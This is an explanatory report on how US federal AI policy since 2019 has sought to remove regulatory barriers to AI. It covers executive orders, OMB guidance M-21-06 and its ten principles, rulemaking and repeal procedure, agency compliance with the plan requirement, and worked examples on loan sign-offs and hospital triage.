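# Removing federal regulatory barriers to AI in the United States since 2019

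## What is a regulatory barrier to AI, and who can remove it?

A regulatory barrier to artificial intelligence (AI) is a law, rule, guidance document or procedure that prevents, delays or raises the cost of developing or using AI, whether or not it was written with AI in mind. In February 2019 President Donald Trump signed an executive order (a written instruction to the executive branch) on American leadership in AI. He directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues instructions to agencies and reviews their rules, to advise agencies on reducing such barriers. Joe Biden, president from 2021 to 2025, put more weight on safeguards. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on the first day of his second term, and three days later signed one with "Removing Barriers" in its title. In *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence*,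 Hendrix and Lennett (2026) describe the following year as a pursuit of technological dominance, partly through deregulation and partly through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In June 2026 Trump also ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable AI models before release.

Calling a rule a "barrier" describes it from the developer's point of view. Requiring a doctor to confirm a diagnosis slows a company that sells diagnostic software, but the doctor also catches some of the software's mistakes. Whether to remove the requirement depends on how many mistakes doctors catch and how much delay it causes.

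### Regulation without an AI law

Congress has never passed a general law on AI. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) found no federal legislation that gave any agency broad authority over AI, only narrower provisions. Seven months later, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lattof, 2026), a brief for Colorado's legislature, still found that executive orders did the most to define national policy. By September 2026, members of Congress had become more willing to regulate AI but had no quick way to pass a law, according to *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026). *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that month that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned AI's effect on electricity bills.

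Regulators apply laws to AI that Congress wrote for other things. The Food and Drug Administration treats many diagnostic programs as medical devices. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets the safety standards that a driverless car must meet. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company that deceives consumers about an AI product, as it can with any other product.

In September 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public which federal rules hinder AI. Its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that most federal regimes predate modern AI and assume that people operate the systems. Such regimes require decisions and the reasons for them to be traceable to a person, place liability on a person or an identifiable point in an organisation, and use testing procedures suited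 to products that stay the same after approval. OSTP also wrote that the country could not realise AI's benefits through "complete de-regulation", because public trust and adoption depend on suitable rules.

### Five kinds of barrier

OSTP sorted the barriers into five kinds, and the sorting matters mainly because each kind calls for a different remedy.

A *regulatory mismatch* exists where a requirement assumes a human but regulators could achieve its purpose another way. For instance, vehicle safety standards assume a human driver, and a requirement that controls be within the driver's reach serves little purpose in a driverless car. OSTP's remedy is flexibility under the existing rule, through waivers, exemptions, pilot programmes, conditional approvals or time-limited experiments.

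*Structural incompatibility*, where the law allows no such flexibility, is harder to resolve. If a statute reserves a decision to a human official, an agency cannot waive that requirement unless Congress has given it the power to do so. OSTP sees a need for new legislation or a full rewrite of the regulations in these cases.

OSTP uses the term *lack of regulatory clarity* for cases where the law plausibly covers an AI system but it is unclear how to comply. One of its healthcare examples involves medical device regulation, which developed around discrete updates, so the developer of a diagnostic tool that updates continuously may not know which changes need a new review. The responsible agency can clarify the requirements through guidance, a technical standard or a statement of its enforcement priorities.

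*Direct hindrance* covers rules aimed at AI itself. OSTP asserted that "a number of regulations" directly hinder AI, but its only example was guidance that keeps federal employees from using AI on their work computers. It named no remedy for this kind of barrier, though an agency can simply withdraw its own guidance. The example is thin evidence for the kind of barrier people are most likely to think of first, and OSTP said it was mainly interested in older rules written without AI in mind.

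OSTP conceded that the last kind, *organisational factors*, is not a legal barrier. For example, an agency may have the power to grant waivers but not use it because its staff do not know about it. OSTP asked the public to suggest remedies, and the obvious ones are training and hiring.

### The instruments, from strongest to weakest

Statutes rank highest among these barriers, and only Congress can change them, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. This may take months, or never happen. A court can strike down a statute only if it conflicts with the Constitution. Congress can also act directly on an agency's rules, by repealing one or by barring the agency from spending money on it. The Congressional Review Act makes repeal faster for a limited period after an agency issues a rule, by letting the Senate reject the rule by simple majority instead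 of the usual 60 votes. The agency may not then reissue the rule in "substantially the same form" without new legislation, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute. Because of the time limit, the Act is useful against recent rules but of little use against the decades-old ones that concern OSTP.

A rule comes next. When Congress delegates the power to make rules, a valid rule binds the public and the courts as a statute would. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) sets out the default procedure under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946:

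1. The agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and cites its legal authority.
2. It takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days.
3. It reviews the comments and may change the proposal.
4. It publishes the final rule with its reasons and its replies to the comments.
5. The rule takes effect, in most cases no sooner than 30 days later.

The White House reviews significant rules before both publications. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, checks that a draft fits the president's policy and circulates it to other agencies. For a rule with large economic effects, the agency must also compare the expected benefits and costs in a benefit-cost analysis and show that the benefits justify the costs. Under Trump's "ten-for-one" policy, an agency that wants a new rule must also identify ten existing ones for repeal.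 The statutory waiting periods total about two months, but with drafting, analysis and review, the whole process commonly takes a year or more.

To repeal a rule, an agency must follow the same steps as for making one, in effect issuing a new rule to replace the old (Bowers and Sheffner, *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, 2021). It can skip public comment for "good cause", if comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It generally cannot avoid these steps by postponing a published rule's deadlines, since courts have treated such a delay as an amendment.

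Courts can vacate a rule, or its repeal, if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure. According to Bowers and Sheffner, an agency that reverses itself must give good reasons for the change, address any earlier factual findings that weigh against it, and consider people who have relied on the old rule. For example, an agency that once found that human review prevents errors must address that finding if it drops the review.

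Guidance is an agency's published statement of how it reads or will enforce the law. It needs no public comment, and the agency can replace it in weeks, or in days if the matter is simple. But guidance does not bind the public. If an agency uses it to impose a real obligation, a court can set it aside as a rule issued without the required procedure.

A waiver leaves a rule in force but lets a named party depart from it, usually for a limited time and under certain conditions. The agency needs legal authority to grant one, and a challenger can contest that authority in court. An application may take weeks or many months, depending on the agency and how much evidence of safety it requires.

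An enforcement choice is the weakest way to remove a barrier. An agency can decide not to enforce a rule, a practice known as forbearance, and the decision can take effect the same day. Courts seldom interfere, because the Administrative Procedure Act excludes from judicial review matters that the law leaves to an agency's discretion, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court presumed that these include decisions not to enforce. But the rule remains law, and the agency's next head can start enforcing it again.

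### Why an executive order repeals no rule

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that American law nonetheless accepts the power as inherent in the office. A valid order has the force of law, but it cannot replace rulemaking. One statute gives an agency authority over a rule, and another prescribes how to undo the rule. A president can order the agency to begin that process and set a deadline for a draft, but the old rule remains binding until the process ends.

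Congress has given the president personally the power to make rules on civil service hiring. *Can a President Amend Regulations by Executive Order?*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a 2018 order in which Trump purported to amend three provisions on such hiring in the Code of Federal Regulations directly, without public comment. Congress has given the president no such power over medical devices or car safety, so the order does not show that a president could amend those rules the same way.

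Presidents acknowledge the limit in the orders themselves. Trump's June 2026 order on advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, closes with the usual provisions that it leaves agencies' legal authority intact, applies only as far as existing law and funding allow, and creates no right enforceable in court.

Orders are also easy to reverse. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces one requirement, that federal contractors tell employees they need not join a union, through four presidents. George H. W. Bush imposed it, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush restored the policy in 2001 and Barack Obama reversed it again in 2009. AI policy has begun to change with administrations in the same way. Biden's order 14110 lasted from 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025, according to the notes in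 the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Trump's later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

### Independent agencies

Congress designed some regulators, such as the FTC, to have some independence from the president. A board or commission leads each one, and by statute the president could dismiss a member only for cause, such as neglect of duty. These agencies were also exempt from OIRA review (Congressional Research Service, 2021). In February 2025, Trump ended that exemption for most of their rules with Executive Order 14215.

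On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court also ended FTC commissioners' protection against dismissal. Trump had removed two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in 2025, citing his administration's priorities rather than any misconduct. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court upheld Slaughter's removal by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision Congress had relied on when creating independent agencies. The majority reasoned that officials who write binding rules, decide cases and sue private parties exercise executive power, and so must answer to the president. The judgment concerns only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies without cause.

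The Federal Reserve, which supervises many of the banks that use AI in lending, is the exception so far. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, the court refused to let Trump's removal of Governor Lisa Cook take effect for now. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that the ruling is interim, since Trump may try again after giving Cook notice and a chance to respond, and lower courts have yet to decide whether the alleged mortgage fraud would be sufficient cause.

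After *Slaughter*, a president can dismiss a commissioner who refuses to propose repealing an AI rule. The replacement must still publish the proposal, respond to public comments and defend the repeal in court, because the decision did not change the Administrative Procedure Act. Dismissals can even slow deregulation if they leave a commission with too few members to act.

### A worked example: the human signature

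Suppose a federal rule requires a named employee to sign off on every loan application decision, and a lender wants an AI system to decide most applications alone. If the president signs an order telling the agency to review such requirements, the rule still binds the lender after the order is signed.

The agency can respond most quickly by announcing that it will not pursue lenders who skip the signature, but those lenders would still be breaking the rule. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, longer than one presidential term, so a later administration could penalise today's conduct. If the underlying statute lets applicants sue, they can still do so.

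If the law allows waivers, the agency could grant this lender one to run its system for, say, two years, on condition that it reports errors and gives rejected applicants access to a person. The agency would learn from the trial, while competitors would remain under the old rule. Guidance would apply to every lender but could change less. The agency might explain that an employee may sign reasons drafted by an AI system, or use an electronic signature, but it could not interpret the rule as if the words "each decision" were not there.

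The agency has to amend the rule to remove the requirement for everyone. It might replace the signature with a duty to name an employee who is responsible for the system and checks a sample of its decisions. It would need to explain why the errors that led it to require a signature no longer justify one, and the amendment would probably take more than a year. If the requirement is in a statute, it is a structural incompatibility rather than a mismatch, and only Congress can remove it.

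A rejected applicant may value the signature for a different reason, as proof that a person considered the case. Rights-based regulation sets duties to protect the rights of the people an AI system affects, and those duties hold even when breaking them would raise total benefits. European Union law tends toward this approach, whereas a regulator using benefit-cost analysis would keep the signature only if its benefits justified the staff time it takes.

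### Main instructions, 2019 to 2026

The June 2026 order is number 14409 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). In September 2026, Trump ordered that the term "artificial intelligence" be replaced with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The same day, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

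| Date | Instruction | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2019 | Executive Order 13859 | Trump directs OMB to advise agencies on regulating AI and reducing barriers |
| 17 November 2020 | OMB memorandum M-21-06 | OMB advises agencies on regulating private-sector AI |
| 3 December 2020 | Executive Order 13960 | Trump sets principles for agencies' own use of AI |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Biden orders work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
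| 20 January 2025 | Executive Order 14148 | Trump revokes order 14110 |
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | Trump orders the removal of barriers and an AI action plan |
| 31 January 2025 | Executive Order 14192 | Trump sets the ten-for-one policy for rules in all fields |
| 3 April 2025 | OMB memorandum M-25-21 | OMB directs agencies to speed up their own use of AI |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan; Executive Orders 14318, 14319 and 14320 | Trump sets policy on AI rules, data-centre permits, federal purchasing and exports |
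| 26 September 2025 | OSTP request for information | OSTP asks the public which federal rules hinder AI |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Trump orders action against state AI laws he considers onerous |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Trump orders a voluntary framework for early federal access to frontier models, the most capable at a given time |
| 29 September 2026 | "Super intelligence" order and industry accord | Trump changes the official term for AI and announces an accord with AI companies |

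## What were agencies told to do in 2019 and 2020, and did they do it?

Trump's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) set six AI objectives for federal agencies. One was to reduce barriers to the use of AI, on the condition that agencies continue to protect civil liberties, privacy, economic and national security, and American values. The other five concerned research funding, access to federal data and computing power, technical standards, training, and protecting American technology from foreign rivals.

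Trump set a series of deadlines, with no penalty for missing them, and did not name any rule for repeal. OMB had 180 days to write a memorandum on how agencies should approach regulating AI, and had to publish a draft for comment first. Agencies with regulatory powers then had another 180 days to review their authority over AI and send OMB their plans for following the memorandum.

OMB missed the first deadline, which was to issue the memorandum in August 2019. It released a draft in January 2020 and, in a Federal Register notice, OMB (2020) asked for comments by 13 March. It issued the final text, M-21-06, on 17 November 2020, about fifteen months late and two weeks after Trump had lost the presidential election. The delay pushed the agencies' deadline to 17 May 2021, almost four months into Biden's presidency.

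### When an agency should regulate

OMB's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (M-21-06, 2020) addresses the heads of all executive agencies, including the independent ones. It covers AI outside the government, not agencies' own systems. Trump's order had defined AI as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which is little use to a regulator, so OMB used a broad definition from a 2018 defence statute. The memo focuses mainly on "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn from data to perform particular tasks.

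OMB told agencies to consider a new rule only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary, and said that not regulating might better encourage innovation. An agency that wanted to regulate first had to describe the problem. This could be a market failure, as when buyers cannot judge a product because only the seller knows how well it works, confusion about what an existing rule requires, or a threat to privacy, equal treatment or national security. The agency then had to consider whether existing federal, state or local law already dealt with the problem, or whether private parties could. If a gap remained, it had to compare the possible responses in a benefit-cost analysis. OMB wanted the results in physical units, such as accidents avoided, as well as in dollars, and a written description of whatever the agency could not quantify.

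Most of this was standard practice. Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, already directed agencies to choose the approach with the largest net benefits, and OMB conceded that many uses of AI raise no new issues. M-21-06 was distinctive because OMB warned mainly about blocking useful products rather than permitting harmful ones. Agencies "must avoid a precautionary approach" that holds AI to "an impossibly high standard". A precautionary regulator restricts a product because it might be dangerous, before the evidence is complete. OMB objected that society would lose the benefits of AI and the United States might lose its lead. It gave no example of an impossibly high standard, so agencies had little help distinguishing one from a strict standard.

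OMB's remedy was to have agencies compare the risk of an AI system with the risk people would face without it. For example, if a program misreads one X-ray in fifty and the radiologists it would replace misread one in twenty-five, refusing the program means accepting twice as many misreadings. Where an AI system lowers the existing risk, OMB said the relevant rules "presumably should permit" it. The word "presumably" lets an agency refuse if it has a reason.

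The argument is good for systems that take over an existing task, provided that somebody has measured how well people perform it, which often nobody has. It is weaker for AI that does something new. In that case, OMB told agencies to evaluate the risks and costs of not using the system, which means forecasting benefits that no one has yet observed.

OMB also preferred performance standards to design rules. A design rule for hospital software might prescribe the type of algorithm, while a performance standard might require the software to catch 98% of emergencies in a test and leave the method to the developer. Because AI changes quickly, OMB expected most design rules to be "impractical and ineffective". Performance standards require testing, so OMB called conformity assessment, the checking of products against stated requirements, essential to the approach. An agency that uses performance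 standards therefore needs test data and people who can judge the results.

### The ten principles

OMB listed ten principles for agencies to take into account, without ranking them. They fall into four groups by function.

| Function | Principles | What OMB asked of agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to regulate | Risk assessment and management; benefits and costs | Accept some risk, compare AI with what it replaces, and seek the largest net benefit |
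| Designing the rule | Flexibility | Prefer performance standards that do not favour one technology |
| Reaching the decision | Public participation; scientific integrity and information quality; interagency coordination | Consult the public, publish the evidence, and work with other agencies through OIRA |
| Protecting people | Public trust; fairness and non-discrimination; disclosure and transparency; safety and security | Address risks to rights and safety, consider discriminatory outcomes, and consider telling people when they are dealing with AI |

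The protective principles gave agencies substantive instructions. Under public trust, OMB wrote that agencies must carefully assess and appropriately address risks to privacy, individual rights, personal choice, civil liberties, health, safety and security. On disclosure, it accepted that agencies may have to require companies to explain their systems in plain language so that people can make informed decisions. It also asked agencies to consider attacks on AI systems and attackers' use of AI.

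Still, OMB gave these protections a limited role. It justified several of them by their effect on adoption, reasoning that a rule that reduces accidents increases public trust and so supports the industry. It mostly told agencies to "consider" issues of discrimination and disclosure, and it asked them to calibrate all ten principles "to optimize net benefits". Agencies were thus to weigh privacy and fairness along with other benefits and costs. These protections set a firm limit only where a statute does, because the memorandum applies only to the extent the law permits.

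A December 2020 Brookings commentary, *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, called the guidance reasoned and its scope reasonable, but said there were "real causes for concern" about its long-term effect on AI regulation.

### A worked example: hospital triage

The difference between weighing fairness and guaranteeing it shows up in a simple case. All the numbers here are invented. A hospital's staff sort arriving patients by urgency and make an error with 6% of them, whoever they are. An AI system would err with 2.5% of patients in a group that makes up 80% of arrivals, and with 10% of the remaining 20%. Its overall error rate is

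0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 2% + 2% = 4%.

The table gives the results for 10,000 patients. The last column adds an option in which the hospital uses the AI system only for the larger group.

| | Staff only | AI for everyone | AI for the larger group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among 8,000 patients in the larger group | 480 | 200 | 200 |
| Errors among 2,000 patients in the smaller group | 120 | 200 | 120 |
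| Total errors | 600 | 400 | 320 |
| Overall error rate | 6% | 4% | 3.2% |

If every error does the same harm, the AI system passes the comparative test because it prevents 200 errors overall, and under OMB's presumption the rules should permit it. But patients in the smaller group suffer 80 more errors than before, while those in the larger group suffer 280 fewer. An agency that counts errors would therefore reject the system only if it gave each error in the smaller group more than 3.5 times the weight of one in the larger group. Order 12866 allows some such weighting because it includes "distributive impacts" and "equity" among the benefits to be maximised, but OMB suggested no weight.

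The fairness principle requires the agency to look at the two groups separately. It must consider whether the system produces discriminatory outcomes and whether it reduces discrimination compared with the existing process. Here the staff treat both groups alike, while the AI system produces a gap of 7.5 percentage points between them, so the system does worse on fairness even though it makes fewer errors in total. OMB did not say whether fairness or total errors should take priority. An agency could approve the system and comply with the memorandum, as long as it had considered the gap openly. A regulator that guaranteed each group at least its present level of safety would have to reject the system or impose conditions.

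Considering the groups separately also reveals the third option, which produces fewer total errors than either of the others and leaves nobody worse off. OMB's presumption compares only the situations with and without the AI system, so it would not lead an agency to this option. The full benefit-cost analysis might, because it covers several alternatives. But the hospital would need a lawful and practical way to tell the groups apart. That is easy if the smaller group consists of children. If it is a racial group, sorting patients by race would itself raise a problem under anti-discrimination law.

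OMB also asked whether AI changes the type of error. Suppose 150 of the staff's 600 errors are missed emergencies and the rest are false alarms, while 240 of the AI system's 400 errors are missed emergencies. If a missed emergency does five times the harm of a false alarm, the staff's errors add up to 1,200 units of harm (150 × 5 + 450) and the AI system's to 1,360 (240 × 5 + 160). The AI system then does more harm despite making fewer errors, and the presumption in its favour no longer holds. An agency therefore needs more than a developer's overall error rate to apply the test.

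### Alternatives to a new rule

An agency may conclude that existing rules suffice or that a new one would cost more than it is worth. It can then do nothing, or choose among four alternatives that OMB described:

- *Guidance for a sector.* The agency explains how existing law applies, or publishes a framework for testing and deployment. OMB recommended this where unclear rules may be holding companies back.
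- *Pilot programmes and experiments.* The agency uses its existing powers to grant waivers or exemptions, and may collect data from the trial to inform later rules.
- *Voluntary consensus standards.* Companies and other interested parties agree on technical standards, which agencies must prefer to standards of their own where the law and practicality allow.
- *Voluntary frameworks.* Agencies promote or develop tools, datasets and guidelines, such as a method for managing risk, that companies may adopt if they wish.

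OMB saw a danger in relying on industry standards, because established companies can write them to suit themselves. It told agencies to make sure that such standards do not entrench those companies or keep newcomers out.

All four alternatives concern what to do in place of a new rule. The memorandum says little about existing rules. Its section on reducing barriers gives four examples: opening federal data to researchers, communicating with the public about AI, taking part in setting technical standards, and cooperating with other countries. None of these removes a rule. In an appendix, OMB encouraged agencies to review existing rules and remove those that impede "net beneficial" AI systems. It also told them to consider the effect of federal rules on state law, and acknowledged that they might act against burdensome state requirements. Trump had asked for ways to reduce barriers, but OMB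 mostly advised agencies on how to avoid creating them and left the search for existing barriers to the agencies' plans.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The January 2020 draft of OMB's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020) already contained the ten principles, the warning against precaution, and the instruction to compare AI with the systems it would replace. The final text added a presumption that rules should permit AI that lowers risk, whereas the draft had treated lower risk only as a factor to consider. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis, *White House Finalizes AI Regulatory Framework and Directs Agencies to Develop Plans*, describes this as an explicit direction to approve AI that demonstrably reduces risk. That description is slightly too strong, because the final text includes the word "presumably".

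Other additions favoured regulation, and the firm saw a slight shift in that direction overall. OMB added health, safety and security to the risks agencies must address, and recognised that AI might be used in ways that break anti-discrimination statutes. It also added that narrow, evidence-based rules aimed at specific risks could help American companies compete. Two other changes from the draft were the inclusion of voluntary frameworks among the alternatives to regulation and a requirement that agencies post their plans online.

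OMB dropped two passages from the draft that have since become more important. The first warned that data quality and changes in how people work with AI may alter its risks. In the triage example, nurses who come to trust the software may stop catching its mistakes, and the 4% error rate from a trial would then be too low. The second expressly excluded "general" AI, including systems that work across many fields at a human level or improve their own abilities. The final text omits this exclusion but still focuses on narrow AI, so it offers little guidance to agencies dealing with the general-purpose models of the 2020s.

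### What the agencies had to report

OMB's template for the plans is two pages long and has five headings:

1. statutes that direct or authorise the agency to regulate AI specifically;
2. information the agency already collects about private-sector AI;
3. priority uses of AI within the agency's regulatory authority;
4. existing processes, policies or regulations that inhibit the development or sale of AI;
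5. planned or possible regulatory actions on AI.

The fourth heading matters most for removing barriers. If every regulator had filled it in after asking companies and others, as OMB required, the government would have had a public list of barriers by mid-2021. The first heading was less well designed, because an agency that relied on general statutes could truthfully answer "none" and still have wide power over AI products.

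### How many agencies answered

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) checked whether agencies had carried out these instructions. They divided Executive Order 13859 and two measures on the government's own AI, Executive Order 13960 and the AI in Government Act of 2020, into 45 requirements. In October and November 2022, they searched public documents for evidence that officials had met each one. They counted late work as done and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where the evidence was ambiguous.

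They could verify that about 27% of the requirements had been implemented. Another 16% had not been, and the public record was inconclusive for the remaining 58%. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Implementation of Order 13859 was better than average, with nine of its 23 requirements met. Some of these were substantial, such as a plan for federal work on technical standards, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in August 2019. Only one of the 23, the requirement for agency plans, was clearly unmet.

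To count the plans, the researchers first had to guess which agencies were required to produce one. Trump's order covered "implementing agencies" with regulatory powers and let the heads of a White House committee decide which agencies counted as implementing. The committee never published a list, and a member the researchers asked did not reply. They settled on 41 agencies: the 15 cabinet departments, 19 independent regulators, six other cabinet-level bodies and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). To find each agency's plan, they tried the web address that OMB had prescribed, a general web search, the agency's own search engine and the government's AI website.

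Eighteen months after the deadline, they found five plans, or 12% of the total. The five came from the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services (HHS) and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and USAID. None came from an independent regulator or from the Department of Transportation, even though the department oversees car safety and civil aviation, two fields in which AI developers face many federal rules.

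Most of the five plans contained very little. The Department of Energy wrote "None" under every heading. Its *M-21-06* (2021), a web notice dated three months after the deadline, stated that the department had "no information" in response to the memorandum. EPA and USAID identified no relevant statutes, barriers or planned regulatory actions, though EPA mentioned some early work on its own AI strategy.

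HHS responded in detail. According to Lawrence and colleagues, it listed 11 statutes, including two that do not mention AI but might give the department indirect authority. It also listed 32 collections of information, 12 priority uses (among them an algorithm for treating wrist fractures), four planned regulatory actions and ten barriers. The barriers included data silos (health data held in separate systems that do not share it), intellectual property, and concerns about sharing data under HIPAA, the main federal law on the privacy of medical records. Veterans Affairs named three privacy laws as barriers: HIPAA, the Privacy Act of 1974 and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act.

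In total, therefore, two agencies publicly identified 13 barriers. Agencies could not remove the ones named here simply by repealing an outdated rule. Data silos are largely a technical and organisational problem. The privacy laws are statutes, so only Congress could change them, and they protect privacy, one of the interests that Trump told agencies to safeguard while reducing barriers.

### Why so few plans appeared

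Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a lack of capacity. They say agencies lacked the technical experts, staff and committed leaders they needed, and that vague instructions made matters worse by leaving each agency to work out whether it had to comply. They cite Bolton, Potter and Thrower, who studied 22,000 regulations reviewed by OIRA and found that vacancies, thin staffing and heavy workloads made it harder for presidents to advance their priority rules. HHS also fits this explanation, since it had already written an AI strategy and its Food and Drug Administration had an action plan for AI in medical devices.

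Lack of capacity is probably only part of the explanation. Properly reviewing every rule that might impede AI takes expertise, but the Energy Department completed the form with a single word. That 36 agencies did not post even this much suggests that many of them ignored the request, did not know about it or thought it did not apply to them. The researchers do not rule out other causes. Officials may put less effort into a policy that they expect the next president to drop, or into a task that is far from their main work and that nobody enforces. The first of these is especially plausible for M-21-06, because a defeated administration issued it and the plans were due under its successor. The study cannot separate these causes. It also has no comparable figures for requirements unrelated to AI, so agencies may be just as slow to meet other presidential requirements.

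The count covers only plans that agencies posted publicly. Trump's order required agencies to send their plans to OMB, and OMB told them to post the plans as well, so an agency could have sent a plan without posting it. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), an earlier version of the study, therefore slightly overstates the result when its summary says that 88% of agencies "failed to provide" plans. The list of 41 agencies is also broad, since it includes OMB, which would have had to send a plan to itself, and small bodies such as the Federal Maritime Commission that may have had no AI to regulate. But the share is still low among the 15 cabinet departments alone, where only three, including Energy, published plans (20%).

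### After 2021

The change of president did not cancel the instructions. Davis Wright Tremaine noted when OMB issued M-21-06 that Executive Order 13859 would remain in effect until a president modified or revoked it, though a new administration could bring its own priorities to the agencies' plans. On his first day in office, Biden revoked two of Trump's general deregulation orders, 13771 and 13777, which OMB had cited in M-21-06 as the framework for repealing rules that impede AI. He left order 13859 in place, and Lawrence and colleagues still treated it as binding in 2023. The later status of M-21-06 is less clear. There seems to be no clear public statement that OMB has withdrawn it, nor any sign that OMB has pressed agencies for the missing plans.

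Agencies also had to publish inventories of their own AI systems. The Stanford findings, released in December 2022, prompted several agencies, including the Departments of Education and the Treasury, to post missing inventories or explain why they had none. The 2023 paper does not report agencies posting missing regulatory plans, and nobody appears to have published a count of the plans since. In September 2025, OSTP asked the public which federal rules hinder AI, which is much the same question that agencies should have answered under the template's fourth heading in May 2021.

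## What have agencies been told to remove since 2025?

Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), was the main federal policy on AI for almost fifteen months before Trump returned to office. In it, Biden set out eight principles, including safety, competition, support for workers, civil rights and privacy, and gave agencies a long list of tasks, many with deadlines of 90 to 270 days.

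Many of these tasks were to produce guidelines, studies or tools. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to write guidelines on developing AI safely and on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The Department of Energy had to build tools for checking whether a model's output could create nuclear, chemical or biological threats. A few tasks could lead to binding rules. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring cloud-computing companies to report foreign customers who train large models. He also told officials to work towards making security guidelines mandatory in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. His definition of "agency" left out independent regulators like the FTC, so he could only encourage them to help.

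The order's most direct requirement for developers was to report to the Commerce Department. This requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Commerce had to collect information from companies building "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Each company had to describe its training plans, red-team results, and how it protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output).

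Until Commerce chose other criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report them if they could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size would reach the general threshold for models in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days,

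and would take longer in practice, because clusters do not run at their theoretical maximum. Only a few companies could train on this scale. They had to report but did not need approval, so a company with worrying test results could still release its model.

### What the revocation ended and what it left

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. Agencies no longer had to finish the tasks Biden had set, and the Commerce Department no longer had to collect reports from developers. The department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalised it.

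Everything that agencies had already issued stayed in place after the revocation until somebody replaced or withdrew it. This included NIST's guidelines, the Labor Department's advice to employers and OMB's memoranda on the government's own AI. The Defense Production Act also remained, so a later president could order the same reports again. Trump left a separate Biden order on building AI data centres in place until 23 July 2025.

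Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review every action that agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify any that might obstruct the new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The agency responsible then had to suspend, revise or rescind the action, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. Until the change was final, it had to grant every available exemption. Trump also gave OMB 60 days to revise two memoranda on federal use of AI, and his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

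The order was narrower than its title suggests. The review covered only actions taken under Biden's order, all less than fifteen months old, so it left out the older rules that assume a human operator. Trump told his advisers to start "immediately" but set no deadline, and there seems to be no public list of what they found.

### Ten repeals for each new rule

On 31 January 2025, Trump signed *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, an order on rules in every field (Federal Register, 2025). It set the ten-for-one policy and required each agency to keep the total cost of its new regulations for fiscal year 2025, minus the savings from repeals, "significantly less than zero". OMB sets each agency's cost allowance for later years. The order exempts rules on the military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs and immigration, and OMB can exempt others.

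The cap counts costs but not benefits. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency wants hospitals to test their AI systems. The rule would cost $40 million a year and prevent $100 million of harm, a net gain of $60 million. To make room for it, the agency repeals ten rules that cost $50 million and prevent $120 million of harm, so the repeals produce a net loss of $70 million. Total costs fall by $10 million, which satisfies the cap, but the public is $10 million worse off. A benefit-cost analysis of each repeal would reveal the problem, but the cap does not require one.

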